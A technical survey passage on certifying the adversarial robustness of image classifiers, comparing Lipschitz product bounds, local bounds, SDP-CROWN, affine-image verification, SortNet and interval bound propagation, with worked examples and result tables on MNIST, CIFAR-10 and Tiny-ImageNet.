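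K comes from the spectral norms of the layers. Power iteration estimates each norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's weight matrix W and then by Wᵀ. For the matrix diag(3, 2), each round multiplies the ratio of the second component to the first by 4/9, so the vector soon points in the direction that W stretches most. The weights change little between training steps, so each step can start from the previous step's vector and run only a few iterations. After training, the iteration must run until it converges, but only once per network.

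Normally trained networks for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet had product bounds above 10 million. The table shows how much GloRo training reduced these bounds. It also lists the steepest slopes that a search found. The last column is an average over the balls around the test images.

| Dataset | Product bound | Steepest slope found anywhere | Steepest slope found near test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
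| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

On CIFAR-10, replacing the product bound with the steepest slope found would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. The higher figure would not be validly certified, but it means an exact global constant could add at most about six points.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, GloRo's certified accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 51.3% for BCP, an earlier method by Lee and colleagues that combines interval bounds with a global Lipschitz bound. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds with GloRo and 5.8 seconds with BCP. On MNIST at radius 1.58, certified accuracy was 62.8% with GloRo and 47.9% with BCP. However, the GloRo networks used MaxMin activations and the BCP networks used ReLU.

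### What the GloRo theorem proves

Leino and colleagues also proved that a local constant has no advantage in principle over a global one. If a local constant certifies a finite set of points at radius ε for some two-class network, then there is another function that makes the same predictions on those points and whose global constant certifies all of them.

Two points of S with different predictions must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need to have both predictions. Leino and colleagues construct g from a diagram of the regions closest to each point, but a simpler function also works:

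g(x) = ½ (distance from x to the nearest negative point − distance from x to the nearest positive point).

Moving x by r changes each distance by at most r, so g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. At a positive point, the second distance is 0 and the first is more than 2ε, so g is greater than ε and the point is certified. The same argument works for negative points.

This g is a nearest-neighbour classifier that memorizes S, so it may do badly on new images. The signed distance to the original network's decision boundary is also 1-Lipschitz, and it makes the same predictions as the network everywhere, so it does as well on new images as the network does. But evaluating it at an image would solve the NP-hard problem that complete verifiers solve, so there is probably no fast way to construct it for every network.

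The theorem does not limit the size of g or show that training can find it. It also concerns the true global constant, whereas GloRo certifies with the product bound, which could be much larger for a network that computes g. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such a network and that the estimated bound may be too loose. Their measurements suggest that training does not find one. The local and global constants are equal in their construction, but on Tiny-ImageNet the steepest slopes found near test images averaged only 6% of the product bound.

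### Training with a local bound

In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a local bound during training. They find the neurons whose output can't change within the ball around the input and delete the corresponding rows and columns from the weight matrices. The local bound is the product of the spectral norms of the reduced matrices, which can't exceed the product for the full matrices.

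An ordinary ReLU has a constant output only when it is off. Huang and colleagues therefore cap each ReLU at a learned maximum, so that its output is also constant for large inputs. In their example, two layers with weights diag(3, 2, 1) and a cap of 1 feed an output that sums the three neurons. Within a radius of 0.1 of the input (1, −1, 0), the first neuron stays at its cap, the second stays off and only the third can vary, so the Lipschitz bound falls from 15.6 to 1.

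Neurons that are always on do not tighten the bound. At x = 1 and radius 0.5, both ReLUs in f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x + 2) stay on. Without caps, the method therefore deletes nothing and the bound remains 5.10, although the true local constant is 1.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy, in percent. The ℓ2 radius is 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for the other datasets.

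| Dataset | Activation | Loss | Earlier method | With local bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ReLU | GloRo | 92.9 / 50.1 | 96.3 / 55.8 |
| | ReLU | BCP | 92.4 / 47.9 | 93.0 / 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | GloRo | 70.7 / 49.3 | 76.4 / 51.3 |
| | ReLU | BCP | 65.7 / 51.3 | 70.7 / 54.3 |
| | MaxMin | GloRo, then BCP | 77.0 / 58.4 | 77.4 / 60.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ReLU | GloRo | 31.3 / 13.2 | 37.4 / 13.2 |
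| | ReLU | BCP | 28.7 / 20.0 | 30.8 / 20.7 |
| | MaxMin | GloRo, then BCP | 35.5 / 22.4 | 36.9 / 23.4 |

With the local bound, certified accuracy never falls and accuracy on unaltered images always rises. The MaxMin rows don't isolate the bound's effect, however, because they pair the global bound with GloRo's loss and the local bound with BCP's. Huang and colleagues report the best of three runs, and on CIFAR-10 the ReLU network averaged 54.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

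Changing the activation from ReLU to MaxMin helped more than replacing the global bound with a local one. With MaxMin and a global bound, GloRo had reached 62.8% on MNIST, seven points more than the ReLU network with a local bound. On CIFAR-10, switching to MaxMin added 9.1 points to GloRo, while the local bound added 2.0.

The local bound raises certified accuracy mainly when it is used during training. On CIFAR-10, applying it to an already trained BCP network raised certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%, while a network trained with the local bound reached 54.3%. Even for that second network, the global bound alone certified 51.0% of the images, and another 35.2% were misclassified or vulnerable to an attack. That left 13.8% for the local bound, which certified about a quarter of them.

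Training on CIFAR-10 took 69.8 seconds per epoch, compared with 6.5 for GloRo and 26.0 for BCP, because every image needs its own power iterations. Using too few iterations can greatly reduce certified accuracy. When Huang and colleagues started from random vectors and used two iterations per step, the network classified 76.7% of unaltered images correctly but had a certified accuracy of 0.5%. Certifying a CIFAR-10 test set took about 7 minutes.

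Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, and the global bound has proved easier to scale, as LiResNet's later results show.

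## The same networks certified by the product bound, SDPs and bound propagation

Most of the comparisons so far differ in both the network and the certifier. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) isolated the certifier's effect for ℓ2 perturbations by running nine certifiers on the same weights. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a stronger verifier and added five networks not trained to have a small Lipschitz bound.

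### Bounding the margin directly

A verifier can compute a lower bound on the margin within the ball without using a Lipschitz constant, and a positive bound certifies the image. This can certify a larger radius than even the exact local Lipschitz constant does. For ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) at x = −2, with the threshold at 1, interval arithmetic certified a radius of 2.33, while the local constant gave 2.

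More accurate forms of bound propagation use straight lines instead of intervals. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the ReLU lies between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with whichever line gives a lower bound, until it reaches a linear function g·x + h of the pixel values. Over a ball of radius r around the image x̂, the minimum of this function is g·x̂ + h − r‖g‖.

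α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to find the values of α that make the final bound as high as possible. β-CROWN adds branch and bound, with an extra parameter for every ReLU that it fixes as on or off. BICCOS, the algorithm in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), also infers new constraints from the subproblems it has already verified. These are not weak baselines. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. One of its developers, Huan Zhang, is also an author of both comparisons.

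### A ball inside a box

Bound propagation suits ℓ∞ perturbations, which fill a box, better than ℓ2 perturbations, which fill a ball. Chiu and colleagues cite a proof that for a box these lines are essentially the best possible as long as the verifier treats each neuron separately. For a ball, the last step minimizes g·x + h over the exact ball, but the lines for the ReLUs have to hold over each neuron's whole interval, whatever the other neurons do. In effect, the verifier puts a box around the ball. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or about 55 times as far for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

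Take a layer of n ReLUs whose inputs x₁ to xₙ fill a ball of radius r around zero, and suppose the margin is a constant minus

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ⋯ + ReLU(xₙ).

The sum reaches its maximum, √n·r, when all the inputs equal r/√n. Each input ranges from −r to r, so the upper line for each ReLU is (x + r)/2. Adding up n of these lines gives half the sum of the inputs plus n·r/2, which is at most √n·r/2 + n·r/2 over the ball. With 100 neurons, bound propagation therefore allows for a loss of 55r when the true maximum is 10r. The product bound is exact here because the output weights are 100 ones, with a norm of 10.

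Branch and bound can reduce the error by fixing ReLUs as on or off one at a time, but it needs many splits when a large share of them can switch. This is why β-CROWN and BICCOS work in ℓ2 mainly at small radii, where most ReLUs can't switch.

### SDP-CROWN's extra parameter

Semidefinite relaxations can describe the ball as a whole, but they need a matrix with one entry for every pair of neurons. The first layer of the largest network in the comparison has 32,768 neurons, so its matrix would have about a billion entries. SDP-CROWN keeps α-CROWN's backward pass and changes only the constant term of each linear bound, adding one parameter, λ, per layer.

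For a layer whose inputs z lie in a ball of radius ρ around ẑ, the verifier needs a constant h for which

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h

holds throughout the ball. Here c contains the coefficients that arrive from the later layers, and g contains the slopes of the chosen lines. Chiu and colleagues derive h from a semidefinite relaxation, but a shorter argument leads to the same formula. For any positive λ, the expression λ(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²)/2 is never positive inside the ball. Adding it to c·ReLU(z) − g·z can therefore only lower the value, so the minimum of the result over all z is a safe choice of h. The result also splits into a separate quadratic for each neuron, so the minimum is easy to compute:

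h = −½ [λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ], with φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so gradient ascent can search for the best one and stop at any time.

If the ball is centred at zero, the best λ gives the constant h = −ρ‖φ‖, where ‖φ‖ is the Euclidean length of φ. α-CROWN's constant is −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of φ's entries, which can be up to √n times larger in size if φ has n entries. In the example with 100 neurons, the constant's size falls from 50r to 5r, and the whole bound becomes 10r, which is exact. Chiu and colleagues prove that for a ball centred at zero no better constant exists for the given slopes. Their guarantee doesn't cover other centres or deep networks.

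SDP-CROWN also needs a ball for every hidden layer. The ball's centre is the layer's input at the original image, and its radius is the original radius times the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices up to that point. (The paper's formula for the centre leaves out the ReLUs, which must be a misprint, because the ball could then miss the layer's actual inputs.) SDP-CROWN therefore still uses the product bound inside the network, and works well only where that bound is reasonably small.

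### Two remaining sources of looseness

The 2026 paper divides SDP-CROWN's remaining error into geometric loss, which comes from enclosing a layer's inputs in too large a shape, and functional loss, which comes from choosing poor linear bounds over that shape.

Two neurons are enough to show the geometric loss. Let

z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂,

where (x₁, x₂) lies in a disc of radius 1 around zero. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) form a thin ellipse, tilted by 45°, which extends 1.41 from its centre in one direction and 0.14 in the other. The difference z₁ − z₂ is never more than 0.2, so ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) isn't either. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipse in a circle of radius 1.41. An extension allows ellipses with different widths along the two axes, but they can't be tilted, and in this example the extension gives the same circle. Within the circle, ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) can be as large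 as 1.41, or 1.005 if the verifier also uses the interval for each neuron. The verifier has lost the information that the two neurons rise and fall together, which is also what makes the product bound loose.

The affine-image version keeps the equation z = Wx + b as a constraint, together with an ellipsoid for x. For the first layer, this describes the possible inputs exactly. For later layers, the only error in the shape is carried over from the previous layer.

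The functional loss comes from the slopes g. SDP-CROWN took g from α-CROWN, which had chosen it for a box, and improved only the constant h. The formula for h is valid for any g, and the new version optimizes both together.

Keeping the equation z = Wx + b makes the optimization harder, because the problem no longer splits into one quadratic per neuron. The bound now contains a penalty σ, which must be at least the largest eigenvalue of

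M = D Wᵀ Λ W D,

where D is a diagonal matrix of the ellipsoid's half-widths and Λ is a diagonal matrix with one multiplier per neuron. Enforcing this exactly would require a large, dense semidefinite program at every step. SDP-CROWN in effect used the square of the spectral norm of WD times the largest multiplier. The new version uses weighted row sums:

σ = maxᵢ Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| · lⱼ/lᵢ,

for any positive weights l, which the verifier also optimizes. (Diagonal entries keep their sign, and negative sums count as zero.) This condition, called scaled diagonal dominance, rests on the same inequality that makes SLL layers 1-Lipschitz.

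In the two-neuron example, suppose the first neuron's multiplier is 1 and the second's is 0. M then has the rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.01), and its largest eigenvalue is 1.01. The old rule gives 2, plain row sums give 1.1, and row sums with weights of 1 and 0.1 give exactly 1.01. When no entry of M is negative, the best weights give the largest eigenvalue exactly, so the method loses accuracy only by ignoring cancellation between positive and negative entries.

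Convolutions make the row sums fast to compute. Two pixels have a nonzero entry in M only if some position of the sliding kernel covers both. For a 4 × 4 kernel on a colour image, each row therefore has at most 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 nonzero entries out of 3,072, and the program never has to store the full matrix.

With branch and bound, each split adds one parameter, as in β-CROWN. The verifier computes the multipliers in M once, before the first split, and keeps them fixed for all subproblems. This makes the bounds somewhat looser but avoids repeating the slowest step.

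### Nine networks with small product bounds

The 2025 comparison used the first 200 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and one fixed radius per network. To get small Lipschitz bounds, Chiu and colleagues trained networks with existing architectures normally, then trained a second copy of each from scratch to imitate the first one's outputs while keeping the copy's spectral norms small. The resulting networks have product bounds between 0.79 and 1.53, except for the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network, whose bound is 5.13. This training resembles that of GloRo and LiResNet more than ordinary training, so the results do not show how verifiers perform on arbitrary networks.

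The product-bound certificate uses the difference between two classes' output weights, as in Tsuzuku and colleagues' sharper formula. The attack upper bound comes from projected gradient descent, a standard attack that is weaker than AutoAttack, so the networks' true robust accuracy may be slightly lower than the bound. The table shows the 2026 paper's results as percentages. Methods that use branch and bound had 150 seconds per image.

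| Network and ℓ2 radius | Clean | Product bound | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP, 1.0 | 79 | 29 | 1.5 | 39 | 32.5 | 44 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, 0.3 | 87.5 | 77.5 | 0 | 16.5 | 81.5 | 84 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| MNIST ConvLarge, 0.3 | 89.5 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 79.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 84 |
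| CIFAR-10 CNN-A, 24/255 | 62 | 39 | 7.5 | 20 | 49 | 51.5 | 54 | 55.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B, 24/255 | 66 | 33 | 0 | 3 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 58 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C, 24/255 | 51 | 36.5 | 24.5 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 45 | 45.5 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, 24/255 | 60.5 | 33 | 6 | 18 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 51 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep, 24/255 | 53 | 39.5 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 74 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

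The product bound certifies more images than α-CROWN on all nine networks and more than β-CROWN on eight. BICCOS certifies at most 1.5 percentage points more than β-CROWN. ConvLarge has 2.5 million parameters and 65,546 neurons. On this network, β-CROWN certified 5% of images in the 2025 comparison, with a limit of 300 seconds, and 6% in 2026, with half the time on newer hardware. The product bound certified 47.5% and took 1.2 seconds to compute for the whole network.

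Tightening the bound on the Lipschitz constant hardly helps. In the 2025 comparison, LipSDP certified 39% on CNN-A, the same as the product bound, after 1.7 hours of computation. The program was too large to solve for the whole network, so Chiu and colleagues applied it to two layers at a time. On networks that LipSDP could handle whole, it gained only 1 to 2 points over the product bound: from 29% to 30.5% on the MNIST MLP, from 77.5% to 78.5% on the MNIST ConvSmall and from 36.5% to 38.5% on CNN-C. Training against the spectral norms had probably already removed most of the looseness that LipSDP could.

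SDP-CROWN certifies 2.5 to 16.5 points more than the product bound because it also uses the network's behavior around each image. The affine-image version with branch and bound comes within 2 points of the attack upper bound on every network and matches it on the MNIST ConvSmall. The true robust accuracy of these networks at the chosen radius is therefore known to within 2 points, and a better certifier could add no more than that.

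Despite the new method's name, Chiu and colleagues didn't use the affine-image constraint on these nine networks, because the balls from the product bound were already nearly tight. The gain of 2 to 11.5 points over SDP-CROWN before branch and bound must therefore come mostly from optimizing the slopes. The new method is also faster on ConvLarge, taking 7.7 seconds per image instead of 38.5.

In 2025, BM-Full, a verifier that solves a full semidefinite relaxation for each image, certified 53% on the MNIST MLP. It took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other eight networks. The attack upper bound was 54% at the time, but the 2026 paper reports 50.5% for what should be the same network and radius. Because this is below the 53% that BM-Full certified, either the setup changed or some of BM-Full's certificates are false.

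With only 200 images, 2 percentage points on ConvLarge correspond to four images. The 70.5% figure has a margin of error of about 6 points as an estimate for the full test set. Comparisons between the certifiers are more reliable because they all ran on the same images.

These results also understate how well the product bound works on by-construction networks. On ConvLarge, the accuracy it certifies is 25 points below the attack upper bound. On Trockman and Kolter's orthogonal network with MaxMin, the gap was only 6 points, even though the radius was 4.5 times as large and the upper bound came from AutoAttack, a stronger attack. A better verifier could therefore gain at most 6 points on that network at that radius.

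### Five networks with large product bounds

The other five networks come from earlier verification papers and were trained normally or adversarially, without limiting the Lipschitz constant. For these networks, Chiu and colleagues did use the affine-image constraint, but only for the first layer. NOR stands for normal training and ADV or Adv for adversarial training. The last column gives the average time per image for the affine-image version with branch and bound.

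| Network and ℓ2 radius | Clean | Size of product bound | Certified by product bound | β-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | With branch and bound | Attack upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 98.5 | 1,132 | 0 | 29.5 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 | 27 s |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 98.5 | 514 | 0 | 2.5 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 | 7 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 80.5 | 325 | 0 | 24 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 | 40 s |
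| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 70.5 | 632 | 0 | 12.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 | 49 s |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 60.5 | 446 | 0 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 | 43 s |

The product bound certifies no images on any of the five networks. With a bound of 632, an image could need a margin of up to 112 to be certified at radius 32/255. SDP-CROWN also loses much of its advantage, because the balls it uses for the hidden layers grow with the same spectral norms. On CNN-A-Adv, it certifies fewer images than β-CROWN.

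The affine-image version certifies 17 to 57.5 points more than the best earlier method, and 27 to 63.5 points more with branch and bound. To separate the two improvements, Chiu and colleagues plotted the average lower bound on the margin against the radius. Optimizing the slopes tightened the bound, adding the affine-image constraint tightened it again, and optimizing the weights l gave the best result. The bounds from α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN were close to the new method's at small radii but worsened much faster as the radius grew.

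On the three CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy is still 11 to 14.5 points below the attack upper bound, so that share of the images remains undecided.

CNN-A and CNN-A-Adv have the same architecture, so comparing them shows how much training for a small product bound reduces accuracy. CNN-A classifies 62% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 70.5% for CNN-A-Adv. Under attack, CNN-A's accuracy falls to 55.5% at radius 24/255, while CNN-A-Adv's falls to 63.5% at the larger radius of 32/255. CNN-A-Adv is therefore probably the more robust network, even though the product bound cannot certify it at all.

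Post-hoc certification recovers much of that robustness. It certifies 49% for CNN-A-Adv at 32/255, and therefore at least 49% at the smaller radius of 24/255, where the product bound certifies 39% for CNN-A. But the same verifier certifies 54% for CNN-A at 24/255. CNN-A-Adv might exceed 49% at that radius, but Chiu and colleagues do not report the result. For this small architecture, verifying the ordinary network is better than training for a small product bound and relying on that bound alone, but not clearly better than combining Lipschitz training with a strong verifier.

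Huang and colleagues had run a similar test in 2021, on a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 neurons at radius 36/255. After ordinary adversarial training, α,β-CROWN certified 0% of images. On another of their networks, adversarial training had lowered the product bound from 1.5 billion to about 23,000, which was still far too large for a Lipschitz certificate. When training also encouraged ReLUs to stay on or off within the ball, α,β-CROWN certified 51.1%, and an attack showed that at most 52.4% could be certified, but clean accuracy was only 57.4%. Huang and colleagues' own network of the same size, trained with a local Lipschitz bound, reached 53.5% certified and 70.1% clean accuracy.

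The affine-image results are therefore the first in this line of work to certify a large share of images in ℓ2 for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks without extra training for verifiability. But CNN-A has only 9,326 neurons, about a seventh as many as the network on which α,β-CROWN failed in 2021. Nobody appears to have tried the new method on an unregularized network as large as the 2021 one.

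### The cost of a full test set

At an average of 49.05 seconds per image, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for CNN-A-Adv would take about 136 hours. Chiu and colleagues used a server with four RTX 4090 graphics processors. If the 49.05 seconds is the time on a single processor, running all four in parallel would reduce the total to about 34 hours.

| Network | Method | Certified accuracy | Time for 10,000 images |
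|---|---|---|---|
| ConvLarge, 8/255 | Product bound | 47.5% | 1.2 s, plus one forward pass per image |
| | Affine-image | 66.5% | 21 h |
| | Affine-image with branch and bound | 70.5% | 40 h |
| CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | Product bound | 0% | 0.4 s, plus one forward pass per image |
| | Affine-image | 39.5% | 68 h |
| | Affine-image with branch and bound | 49% | 136 h |

These times are extrapolations from the averages for the smaller samples. They are not much shorter than in the 2021 experiment, where α,β-CROWN took about 150 GPU hours for a test set, or 54 seconds per image. However, the new verifier succeeds on a network without special training.

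Much of the time probably goes to images that the verifier never resolves. On CNN-A-Adv, 14.5% of images are neither certified nor successfully attacked. If all of them ran until the 150-second limit, they would account for about 22 of the average 49 seconds per image. A shorter limit would save many hours and lose only the certificates that take longest to find.

Using the methods in sequence, as Huang and colleagues did with their local bound, can also save time. On ConvLarge, the product bound certifies 47.5% of images almost immediately, and another 27.5% are misclassified or vulnerable to an attack. Only the remaining 25% need the slow verifier. These are likely to be the hardest images, so the total time would fall by less than three quarters. On CNN-A-Adv this approach saves less, because the product bound certifies none of the images.

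The times also cover only one radius. A Lipschitz certificate gives a radius for each image, so one pass over the test set yields certified accuracy at every radius. By contrast, a verifier returns yes, no or unknown for a radius chosen in advance. Brau and colleagues note that a complete verifier can find the radius by bisection, but each step requires another run. Certifying CNN-A-Adv at the three radii customary for Lipschitz networks would take around 400 hours at the same average speed.

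136 hours may be acceptable for evaluating a small network once, but it is much less practical for a system that has to certify new images as they arrive, where even 7 seconds per image is slow. LipNeXt with 64 million parameters uses one forward pass per image and certifies 71.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, slightly more than the best verifier certifies for ConvLarge at 8/255. The two approaches are also currently hard to combine, because the affine-image method supports only ReLU networks, while most of the strongest by-construction networks use MaxMin or absolute values.

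## SortNet and interval-trained ReLU networks under ℓ∞ perturbations

An orthogonal layer preserves the ℓ2 length of a change, but it can make the largest coordinate grow. For example, rotating (0.1, 0.1) by 45° gives (0, 0.141). With n inputs, the largest coordinate can grow by a factor of up to √n. An ℓ2 certificate therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius √n times smaller, or about 55 times smaller for a CIFAR-10 image. LipNeXt's best certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 108/255 is 55.8%, and this guarantee carries over to an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255. The usual ℓ∞ benchmarks on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255. Reaching 8/255 this way would take an ℓ2 radius of 443/255, about four times the largest ℓ2 radius normally used.

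A network that is Lipschitz by construction needs different layers for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2. Certifying an ordinary network after training is easier in ℓ∞, because bound propagation works better on boxes than on ℓ2 balls.

### Why limiting the weights fails

In the ℓ∞ norm, the Lipschitz constant of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The obvious design limits each row's sum to 1 and applies a 1-Lipschitz activation, such as ReLU, to each number separately. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2022) proved that this design fails even on logical OR.

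One classification problem with d inputs assigns the all-zero point to the class "off" and the d points with a single 1 to the class "on". Any two of these points are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a nearest-neighbour classifier certifies a radius of ½ at all of them. A network of the obvious design can't certify a radius larger than 1/(2d) at all of them.

For OR, moving from zero to the point whose only 1 is in position i changes a first-layer neuron by at most |wᵢ|. Over all d positions, these changes total at most Σ|wᵢ| ≤ 1. A neuron in the next layer combines such neurons with absolute weights that also sum to at most 1, so its changes total at most 1 too, and the same holds for every later neuron and both class scores. The changes in the difference between the two scores therefore total at most 2, so for some position the difference changes by at most 2/d. If every point has a margin of at least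 m, the difference must change by at least 2m for each position, because the label changes. So m is at most 1/d, and the certified radius m/2 is at most 1/(2d).

For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the limit is 0.0006, while the usual benchmark radii are 0.1 and 0.3. The example is fairly close to real data because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white.

The missing ability is selecting the largest or k-th largest of many numbers. MaxMin can do this for pairs, and sorting is 1-Lipschitz in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. But Zhang and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks need a depth proportional to d to represent some Boolean functions.

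### Neurons that measure distance

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replaced the usual weighted sum with a distance:

u(x) = maxⱼ |xⱼ − wⱼ| + b.

The neuron outputs the largest absolute coordinate difference between its input and its weight vector, plus a bias. If no input coordinate changes by more than r, no difference changes by more than r, so their maximum doesn't either. A layer of these neurons is also 1-Lipschitz, because the ℓ∞ size of a change in its output is the largest change in any one neuron. The same argument fails for Euclidean distances, because n neurons that each change by r produce an ℓ2 change of √n·r.

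The neuron is nonlinear, so the network needs no activation function. With w = 0 and b = 0, a neuron returns its largest input if none is negative, so it computes OR on 0/1 inputs. Two layers of these neurons can represent every Boolean function. A small distance means a close match, so the class scores are the negatives of the last layer's outputs. The certified radius is half the margin, as for any 1-Lipschitz network in ℓ∞.

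Training is difficult because only one weight per neuron affects the output. If the differences are 0.5 and 0.4, a small adjustment to the second weight changes nothing, so its gradient is zero. A neuron with 3,072 inputs receives a training signal for a single weight from each image. Zhang and colleagues therefore train with the smoother ℓp distance,

(Σⱼ |xⱼ − wⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

which approaches the maximum as p grows. At p = 8, the gradient for the second weight in the example is 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the gradient for the first. At p = 100 it is practically zero. A network with a finite p is not 1-Lipschitz, so the certificate has to use the true maximum.

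With a small ordinary network on top of the distance layers, the 2021 design reached certified accuracies of 93.09% on MNIST at radius 0.3, 35.42% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 16.31% on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255. The best earlier results on the last two datasets were 33.38% and 15.86%, and the earlier Tiny-ImageNet network was 33 times larger. A follow-up paper, *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021), described these networks as only competitive with earlier work, even with the training tricks.

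### SortNet

SortNet, from the 2022 paper, uses all the differences instead of only the largest. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ ⋯ ≥ sₙ be the values |xⱼ − vⱼ| in descending order, where v is the neuron's learned reference point. The neuron outputs

u(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ, with Σᵢ |wᵢ| ≤ 1.

If each input changes by at most r, the k-th largest difference also changes by at most r, so the weighted sum does too. With w = (1, 0, …, 0), the neuron is an ℓ∞-distance neuron without its bias.

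Sorting thousands of numbers for every neuron is slow and makes training harder. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by fixing the weights as a geometric series,

wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1.

The weighted sum is then the average result of a random procedure that keeps each difference with probability 1 − ρ and takes the largest one kept. The i-th largest difference is the result when the procedure keeps it and drops the i − 1 larger ones, which happens with probability (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1). With differences of 0.5 and 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, the output is 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.21 · 0.3 = 0.413. During training, the network runs the random procedure once instead of sorting. Because this sometimes drops the largest differences, training also updates the weights behind the smaller ones. A training step takes about as long as for a standard network, and on a reduced version of ImageNet, SortNet beat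 the previous best certified accuracy with 22 times less training time.

### Interval bound propagation

The rival approach keeps ordinary layers and trains them so that a verifier can prove the network's robustness. Its main tool is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper bounds for every neuron. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns an interval with centre μ and half-width r into one with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is the entrywise absolute value of W. A ReLU acts on each bound separately.

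Take a network with two neurons whose output is the margin of the correct class:

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At the input (0.6, 0.4), let each value change by up to 0.1. The first neuron's input has centre 1 and half-width 0.2, so it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The second has centre 0.2 and the same half-width, so it lies between 0 and 0.4. Therefore m is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. But x₁ − x₂ is never negative in this box, so m equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.6. The interval bound is too low because it combines a small x₁ in the first neuron with a large x₁ in the second. For a general radius ε, the interval bound is m ≥ 0.8 − 4ε, which certifies radii up to 0.2, half the true distance of 0.4.

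Training can remove this error by changing the network. The single neuron ReLU(2x₂) gives the same margin wherever x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, and its interval bound is exact. A loss computed from the interval bound favors the second network over the first, just as a penalty on the product bound favors weights that don't cancel.

Interval bounds are the loosest of the common bounds, but surprisingly they are also the best to train with. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite two findings that help explain this. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimize. In CROWN, for instance, the line below a ReLU switches between slope 0 and slope 1 as the neuron's interval shifts. For an interval from −1 to 1, this switch moves the lowest allowed output from 0 to −1, although the network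 has hardly changed. Mao and colleagues found that training with intervals makes the interval bounds themselves tighter, an effect that other methods don't have.

The price is accuracy. A network trained only on interval bounds must avoid cancellation everywhere, even where a stronger verifier could have handled it.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

Current methods compromise between two estimates of the worst-case loss. Running an attack and computing the loss on the attacked image gives too low a value, because a better attack might exist. The interval bound gives too high a value. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses,

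(1 − α) · loss(attack) + α · loss(intervals),

while CC-IBP mixes the two margins before computing a single loss. Suppose there are two classes, the attacked image has a margin of 2, the interval bound allows a margin of −10, and α is 0.01. CC-IBP computes the loss at a margin of 1.88, which is 0.14. MTL-IBP's loss is 0.23, because the interval term alone contributes 0.1. MTL-IBP thus reacts more strongly to very bad interval bounds.

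Neither mixture is a valid bound, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. After training, a branch-and-bound verifier has to certify each image separately.

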